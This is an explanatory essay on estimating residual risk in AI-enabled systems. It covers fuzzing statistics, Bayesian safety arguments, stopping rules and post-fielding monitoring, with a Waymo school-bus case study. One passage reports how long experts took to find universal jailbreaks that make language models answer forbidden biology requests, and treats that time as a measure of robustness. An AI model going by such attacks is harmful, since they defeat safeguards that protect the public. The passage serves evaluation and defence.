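*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the Good-Turing figure to decide when to release software. The paper shows that this figure slightly overstates the risk on average. In simulations with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.09 per cent and the true average was 7.65 per cent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57 per cent of samples, so a single estimate is not a safe upper limit. For the drone, a rough allowance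 for chance would raise the estimate from 0.7 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

What the estimate measures also depends on what testers divide by. If the drone's 12 kinds of failure occurred 40 times in total, 7/40 estimates the share of future failures that will be of a new kind, about 17.5 per cent, while 7/1,000 estimates the chance that a run will reveal a new kind. In the simulations by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, every user meets some defect, so their estimate is a share of failures. To estimate the chance per user, developers who have only failure reports also need to know how many people used the software without trouble.

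### How well these estimates have predicted

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing by comparing fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a forest. Each random input from the fuzzer is like a trapped animal, and the program's response to that input is like the animal's species. Crashes are too rare to give useful counts, so Böhme mostly counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new kind of crash.

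In one example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. It tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. Twelve hours later, that chance was under one in a million. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was less accurate. At 12 hours it was about 6,370, which implied that the fuzzer had not yet found 22 per cent of them. After a week the fuzzer had found only 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408, so the share missing at 12 hours was probably closer to 9 per cent.

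Böhme tested six programs, running the fuzzer ten times on each. Nobody knew the true number of paths, so Böhme compared early estimates with those made after 100 hours. The average error fell to within 10 per cent in the first 12 hours for four programs and took 48 hours to do so for the other two. After 100 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 66 per cent of the paths in libxml2. Continuing to 800 hours raised the number found from about 7,700 to 10,800, which supports the earlier estimate that many were missing. For OpenSSL, the estimated share found stayed between 85 and 95 per cent while the fuzzer kept finding new paths.

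Fuzzers also use what they find to choose later inputs, so the chance of reaching a given path changes during the test. A lucky input can expose a new region of the program when the search seems nearly complete. Red teams and search algorithms have the same problem.

The accuracy of these estimates was still unsettled in 2025. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs with known totals. For real programs, it proposes grouping the same data into shorter or longer blocks of time and checking whether the estimate changes. Drone testers could do this by counting failures per run and then per day of flying. They have more reason than software testers to be cautious about the estimates, because a fuzzer can run millions of trials and a test range perhaps a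 thousand.

Estimates also depend on what testers count as one kind of failure. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured how much of a system's use falls in conditions with too few examples. When they divided 14 physical activities by the tilt of a body-worn sensor and the intensity of movement, they got 44 and then 78 conditions, and the share of use in conditions with too few examples rose each time. With even finer divisions, about 95 per cent of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. Similarly, testers could count "misses a truck" as one kind of failure or ten. They should set their definition before the test and should normally count failures with the same diagnosed cause as one kind.

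### Using evidence from before the test

Testers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. Engineers may have verified a backup controller or run thousands of simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but the usual methods need a complete prior distribution, which is a description of how likely every possible failure rate was before the test. When there are few failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that even two standard "neutral" priors differ, since the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does.

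Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this choice. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some target. The method then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the target and p the higher limit that the test is meant to prove, the confidence after n clean trials is at least:

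θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The method assumes that the system barely meets the target if the belief is right and barely exceeds the limit if the belief is wrong.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to RAND's problem. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as they are, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. For the drone, suppose the required limit is 1 failure in 100 runs and engineers are 90 per cent confident before testing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The formula gives 76 runs without a failure, compared with about 300 from the 3/n calculation.

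That saving depends on the engineers' 90 per cent confidence being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers have verified separately. This is reasonable for a backup that keeps a drone away from the ground, but much less so for a vehicle detector. The method can also require more miles than ordinary statistics. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles for a claim that RAND's approach could support with 5 billion.

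Incomplete records can make even this method too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. It found that cautious assumptions about the missing detail could still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

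### How much evidence survives an update

After retraining, testers can neither assume that old results still apply nor safely assume that they are worthless. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving an updated vehicle would need if the old version had already completed 69 million miles without a death. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

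| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the update needs more driving than the original vehicle did, because the assessor began with a strong belief that the original was safe but knows only that the update is probably no worse. If engineers have direct evidence about the new version, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

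Confidence of 99 per cent is hard to justify for a learned component. A retrained detector that fixes 60 test cases and breaks 40 others is probably better overall, but those results do not support 99 per cent confidence, and the detector may still be worse at finding some objects, such as fuel tankers.

Moving an unchanged system to new conditions raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle tested in winter and then used in summer, with an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The paper calculates that 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving would add very little. A unit that tested its drone in summer could not use this argument for winter, because the argument requires confidence that the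 new conditions are no more dangerous.

### When service differs from the test

All these estimates describe the mix of conditions in the test. If only 30 of the drone's 300 clean runs took place in low sun, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent for the whole mix but about 10 per cent for low sun. A unit that flies mostly at dusk should use the 10 per cent limit.

Testers should therefore calculate a limit for each important condition, then weight the conditions by how often crews will meet them. They should leave out runs from covering arrays, search algorithms and open exploration, because those runs are not a representative sample of service.

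### Koopman's heavy tail

Finding and fixing failures may achieve little if there are a great many rare kinds. Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and each complete a billion miles of testing:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
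| Kinds seen in the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Result of fixing what appeared | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The two fleets have the same number of surprises per mile, but the Good-Turing estimate can distinguish them. In the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind would have occurred just once by the end of the test. In the other, about 990 of the roughly 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so about 99 per cent of future surprises would also be new. The heavy tail is therefore a stronger objection to finding and fixing surprises than to the estimate. Chao1 is less dependable here, because hardly any kinds would have occurred twice and real surprises would not all be equally rare.

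Koopman invented these numbers, and nobody knows how closely real traffic resembles the second fleet. But a programme can count how many of its own new failures are of kinds that testers have never seen. If most still are after months of fixes, the money is probably better spent on protections that work whatever the cause, such as runtime assurance or a narrower operating envelope. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman regards remote human assistance as an important part of the answer for robotaxis, but warns that companies need to take its effectiveness more seriously.

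### Measuring an attacker's effort

None of these calculations apply to failures caused by an opponent, who does not choose them at random. Red-team results cannot replace a random sample either, because the team repeats attacks that work.

Testers can instead measure how much expert effort it takes to find the next new kind of successful attack. They start measuring after fixing or setting aside the known attacks, and finish when the team succeeds with a different idea. DARPA's SABER score combines effort with damage, but testers need the two separately to decide when to stop testing.

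The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how long the institute's experts took to find "universal" attacks, which make a language model answer a wide range of forbidden requests about biology. They needed 10 minutes to find one for one leading system and over seven hours for another released six months later. The institute found a universal attack on every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown this improvement.

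Those figures also show the measure's weaknesses. The experts broke the weaker system so quickly because they could use a publicly known attack, and publishing an attack on the stronger system could likewise cut its time from seven hours to minutes. The time also varied greatly between companies, types of request and levels of access. Recent systems from some companies still fell to basic attacks, and the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Automated attackers have improved since then, so an hour of an expert's time probably achieves more now. Testers should therefore record computing costs as well as hours.

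A single success is also weak evidence about the average time to success. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one success after seven hours would be consistent with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. If a team works for T hours without success, the average is probably at least T/3 hours, by the same 3/n limit. So 120 hours without success suggest an average of at least 40 hours for a team with the same skills, tools and access, though a better team might need far less.

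### A stopping rule

No single measure covers both accidents and attacks, so a stopping rule needs several. Testers and programme managers should agree on the thresholds before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which ones will be inconvenient. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Measure | Threshold | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Known serious failures | Each is fixed, or an operating limit prevents it | No known serious failure remains likely in permitted use |
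| Representative runs of the final version | 600 without a spoiled mission | Fewer than about 0.5% of missions spoiled |
| Minor failures in those runs | At most one kind seen only once | Roughly, less than a 0.8% chance of a new kind per run |
| Important conditions | At least 60 clean runs in each | A failure rate below about 5% in each |
| Attacks | 120 hours by a new red team without a new kind of success | At least 40 hours per success for a similar team |

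These numbers are only examples. A mapping unit could accept looser ones, while a unit that checks roads for convoys might need several thousand runs or a second, independent way to find vehicles.

If a mission fails because of the drone, engineers fix the cause and testers restart the count on the new version. Testers may carry over some of the earlier runs if they can justify confidence that the new version is no worse. They should not delete the failed run just because engineers fixed its cause, since the fix may have introduced another fault.

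The rule should also cover when to give up on a threshold. Finding each new kind of failure takes about 48 hours of flying at a discovery rate of 0.7 per cent, and about 333 hours at 0.1 per cent. If flying for that long would cost more than the likely harm from the next failure it would find, stopping is reasonable for minor failures but much harder to justify if an undiscovered failure could kill someone. A programme that runs out of money can stop too, but its report should then state which thresholds the system missed, and managers should restrict the system's use accordingly.

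### Who accepts the remaining risk

Meeting every threshold still leaves some risk, and statistics cannot determine how much is acceptable. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas leave the decision to release software to its developer. This arrangement is weak when other people would suffer the harm, because the developer gains from an early release. Testers are also the wrong people to decide, because they would be judging whether their own work was sufficient.

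The decision should belong to someone with authority over how the system is used who will answer for the consequences. For the drone, that is a commander senior enough to cancel the missions or pay for more testing. For a robotaxi, it is a named executive of the operating company, within the regulator's limits. The crews and others exposed to the risk should have a say before that person decides.

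Testers should express the risk in terms this person can use. "An upper limit of 0.5 per cent" is less helpful than "if you fly 1,000 missions a year, failures we have not seen could spoil up to about five of them, and we cannot give you a figure for attacks". The signed decision should name the software version, the permitted conditions, any missed thresholds and a review date. If the version or conditions change, the acceptance should lapse until the same person has seen new evidence.

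## Continuing the tests after the system enters service

A commander accepts the remaining risk for one software version in stated conditions, but both the software and the conditions soon change. Developers retrain the model, the unit moves to a different country, and opponents learn what the vehicle-spotting drone misses by watching it fly. A system in service also runs for far longer than any test. Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so a failure that occurs once in ten million miles would have appeared about every five weeks.

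### What to settle before fielding

Testers should agree with the unit on what to monitor. For the drone, that means automatically checking its images for gradual change, collecting crews' reports of anything odd, and regularly comparing a sample of flights with an independent source. The unit also has to count how often the drone passes a vehicle, because ten missed vehicles a month would be a poor result from 50 passes but a good one from 5,000.

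The plan should also list the events that trigger a retest, and what the unit does in the meantime:

| Trigger | Until the retest is complete | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Most drones keep the old version | All six checks used for a mitigation |
| New camera or processor | Crews fly with the old equipment | Old and new compared case by case, then flights with crews |
| New region or season | A second operator watches the raw video | Representative flights in the new conditions |
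| Alarm for gradual change | Reviewers check a sample of labels | Flights in the changed conditions, if accuracy has fallen |
| Serious failure | An operating limit covers the suspected conditions | Diagnosis, then fresh variants of the failure |
| New kind of attack, seen anywhere | The unit restricts whatever access the attack needs | The red team tries the attack and variants of it |

Restricting the system should be easier than lifting a restriction. Any operator should be able to switch the labels off, and the unit's commander should be able to impose an operating limit the same day. Only the person who accepted the risk should be able to remove the limit, and only after seeing new evidence.

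A rollback, which replaces the current version with an earlier one, needs preparation too. Engineers have to keep the old model and its settings, and check that it still runs on the current hardware. The old model's faults also return, so a unit that goes back to the detector that missed trucks in low sun must also bring back the low-sun limit. Rolling back a software agent changes its later actions but does not recall emails it has already sent.

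Releasing an update in stages limits the harm if the update is faulty. Suppose a unit with 50 drones installs the new version on ten of them, and each of the ten flies three missions a day. After ten days and 300 missions, the unit has a 95 per cent chance of having encountered a fault that spoils one mission in 100, but only a 26 per cent chance for a fault that spoils one in 1,000. The other 40 drones would not have been exposed to either fault.

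The people who design the next test then have to learn about each field failure. One person should be responsible for preserving the data and getting the failure diagnosed. Testers can add the recorded event to the regression set and new variants of it to the withheld set. If the cause is a condition nobody had listed, such as smoke, they add it to the factors in the operating envelope.

### Military, road-vehicle and medical rules

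In DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense requires programme managers to write a sustainment plan that includes criteria for further operational testing after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment, and must identify the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Testers must also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The department leaves each programme to choose its own thresholds and decide who may order a rollback.

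The United Nations' vehicle rules give an outside authority a larger role. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. A manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents once its cars are on the road, have a process for correcting the gaps it finds, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. Under a companion rule, Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must assess whether a software update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, seek approval again. The United States does not apply these regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator generally acts after a defect appears.

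The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the developer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The methods cover data, retraining, the performance each new version must achieve, and how updates reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release a version that meets its terms without a new application. For example, the developer could retrain its software on images from additional scanners, but could not use the plan to add a different diagnosis.

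The FDA's approach suits routine retraining because the developer commits to a pass mark before seeing the results. It is less help with a novel threat, because nobody can plan in detail how to correct a failure they haven't imagined. UN-style reporting is better suited to discovering such failures, provided the manufacturer recognises them as incidents. A military programme could reasonably combine the two, approving ordinary updates in advance and requiring a report and a fresh decision for anything unexpected.

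### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

The problem became public through a video from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle with no safety operator stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side, passing near children getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. It had a record of only that incident but thought earlier ones were likely, given how far the fleet had driven.

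The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. Its drivers had not reported anything, a district police officer said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The video showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

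Waymo was also investigating, and it explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had it.

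The Austin district had meanwhile asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo did not pause the service. The district said that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*).

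Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it on 10 December. The recall changed nothing in the cars, because they already had the software update it described. Waymo believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the Austin count had reached 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

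One of the later cases involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hit, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

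In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which is still open, to establish whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not released the total, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

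At the end of that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two other faults (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of them, failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, looks much like the school-bus failure from the outside but may have a different cause.

### What a better check of the fix would have measured

Waymo wrote in the recall report that it had successfully validated the fix, but did not describe how. The most useful measure would have been the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car moved off too soon, before and after the update. Citation counts cannot provide this. Leaving out holidays, Austin's 19 violations came in about 13 school weeks and the next five in about five and a half, so the rate fell from roughly 1.5 a week to 0.9. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a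 fall at least that large about a quarter of the time. The number of Waymos near school buses may also have changed.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is also hard to interpret without an incident rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since the fix has been much longer, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the cars had improved considerably. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end the violations.

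Waymo also needed to account for the violations that its explanation did not cover. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 14 November. At least seven therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not yet traced them. Some of Austin's violations dated from the first week of school, before most cars had the release that Waymo blamed. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Engineers could have replayed every known violation with the new software to see which ones it did not correct.

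The next step would have been to test new variants, with buses that had different light patterns, on different kinds of road, approached from the front, from behind and from side streets. Waymo did collect such data with Austin's buses in December, but by then it had already declared the fix complete.

The check also had to include the remote assistants. A car that has correctly stopped for a bus with active signals will still drive on if an assistant tells it the signals are off. Suppose that cars send one encounter in ten to an assistant, and that assistants wrongly say the signals are off 2 per cent of the time. Cars would then pass one stopped bus in 500 even if the driving software made no mistakes. Waymo could have measured the real figures by sending assistants recorded scenes during normal shifts, at the image quality and speed they get in service.

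The comparison with human drivers omits how each responds to a ticket. An Austin police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo had paid each ticket on time, which the officer took as proof that it knew about the violations. But a company can pay a ticket without a safety engineer reading it, so an operator should send every citation to the team that investigates failures.

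For other hazards, Waymo has restricted its service until it had a fix. According to NHTSA recall notices, it tightened its weather limits in April 2026 because its cars could drive into flooded roads, and it restricted freeway driving because they could enter closed construction zones. Waymo knew it had no fix in those cases, but it thought it had one for the school buses. A rule agreed in advance would have kept the cars away from school buses at the busiest times until the new version passed on fresh cases, even if Waymo believed the fix worked. Waymo would have lost some business for a few weeks.

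### Who can do this work in the US military

Repeated testing in service requires staff, and the US military has fewer independent test staff than it had in early 2025. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the manual, oversees tests run by the armed services and reports to Congress. Its authorised civilian posts were cut and then restored to only about half their earlier number. Data published by GAO show that the recovery was uneven. Posts in the cyber assessment programme fell from ten to five and then rose to nine, while those for land warfare fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five.

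DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* says 90 were removed from a list of 173, though GAO's figures suggest that 173 remained afterwards. Some programmes left the list because the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

Fast-moving programmes get little of that oversight. As of February 2026, the list included 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which fields equipment sooner by skipping some of the usual steps, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such pathways to avoid tests required by law.

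Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reorganisation in May 2025, saying that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good equipment, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. There is a sound case for faster testing, because troops who wait for a better system have to keep using the old one, and a thorough report on last year's model may be of little use in judging the current one. Testing in small steps, with testers present from the start, also suits software that changes every few weeks. GAO has recommended this approach and acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. DOT&E maintained in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent" evaluations.

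The critics argue that the people developing and buying a weapon have reasons to play down its faults. Congress gave DOT&E responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which matters for any system whose sensors or radio links an opponent can jam.

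Testing can be both faster and independent. An independent tester can join a programme on its first day, as long as someone outside the programme controls the withheld data and receives the results. But this takes more of a tester's time than a single trial at the end, so integrated testing is a poor reason to have fewer testers.

The office that oversees responsible use of AI, whose remit includes testing and monitoring, is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO about problems during that period that the council could have helped with (Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026)). The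 department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing. However, GAO notes that the department's January 2026 AI strategy emphasised speed. The department had also moved its chief AI officer, who previously reported to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief in August 2025.

### The withdrawn test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight. A defence official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

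The concern is reasonable, since a language model can quickly combine remarks scattered across thousands of pages. But federal law requires DOT&E to produce an unclassified annual report and the department to post such reports publicly. POGO could find no exception that would cover the removal. On 17 August the files were still on the same website for anyone who had the addresses. Foreign intelligence services could easily have copied the old reports years ago, so removing them did little to keep them secret. Withholding future reports could protect more, but engineers on other programmes who lack a military access card would find it harder to learn which failures to test for.
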